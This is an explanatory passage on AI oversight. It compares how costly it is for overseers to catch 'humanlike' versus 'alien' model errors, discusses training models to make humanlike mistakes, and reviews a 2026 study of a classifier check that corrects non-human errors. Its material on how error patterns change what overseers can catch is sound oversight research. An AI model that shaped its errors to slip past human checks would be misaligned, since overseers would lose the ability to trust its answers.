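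The first might make errors easier to anticipate and let organisations keep the checks they already use on people's work. But in the costing, this training would swap errors that an overseer can catch with $10 of reading for errors that take $20 of lookups and a list of hard questions to catch. An overseer who only read the answers would catch none of the ten errors instead of all ten. Richardson and colleagues argue that anticipating and reducing humanlike reasoning errors will become more important as models improve, especially in fields such as medicine and law.

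If a developer knows which answers are wrong and could train the model to give humanlike wrong answers instead, they could usually train it to give the right ones. It might be possible to make a model's errors more humanlike overall without identifying each one, for example by teaching it to group objects as people do. That could be worthwhile if the model stayed equally accurate and overseers could check its answers against something other than their own beliefs. No study seems to have done this with a language model and then measured how many errors overseers caught.

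Developers could get some of the benefit with less risk by training a separate model to predict people's mistakes. The Decoder mentions training on students' errors as a possible way to improve difficulty ratings. A model trained this way could list the answers to check, while the model doing the work stayed as accurate as possible.

Some safeguards suited to machines are very simple, such as a short program that counts the letters in a word, which can catch every miscount with very little computation. Others compare a model's answers to several wordings of a question, or compare different models' answers, but these miss any error that all the answers share.

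*Improving Model Safety by Targeted Error Correction* (Mohammadi-Seif and Baeza-Yates, 2026) presents a check that targets alien errors in image classifiers. The check uses the classifier's probabilities to predict whether an answer is wrong and, if so, whether a person might have made the same mistake. With pictures of pets, for example, it leaves suspected confusions between two dog breeds alone, but if it predicts that the classifier has mistaken a cat for a dog, it changes the answer to the most probable cat breed.

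The check reduced confusions between benign and malignant skin lesions by 34%, but it reduced the equivalent errors on prostate tissue by 13% and confusions between cats and dogs by only 8%. About 1,700 of 18,500 pet pictures were still labeled as the wrong animal. Between a third and a half of the answers it flagged as errors were right. Calling the medical errors "non-human" is also questionable because people make some of them too, as Mohammadi-Seif and Baeza-Yates acknowledge. A language model's answers rarely fall into such clear groups, so a similar check on text would need another way to decide which errors are non-human.

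Even a perfect check of this kind would miss the humanlike errors. In the costing, it could replace the $10 of reading but not the $20 of lookups. An organisation that installs one should therefore spend the time saved looking up answers that seem right.
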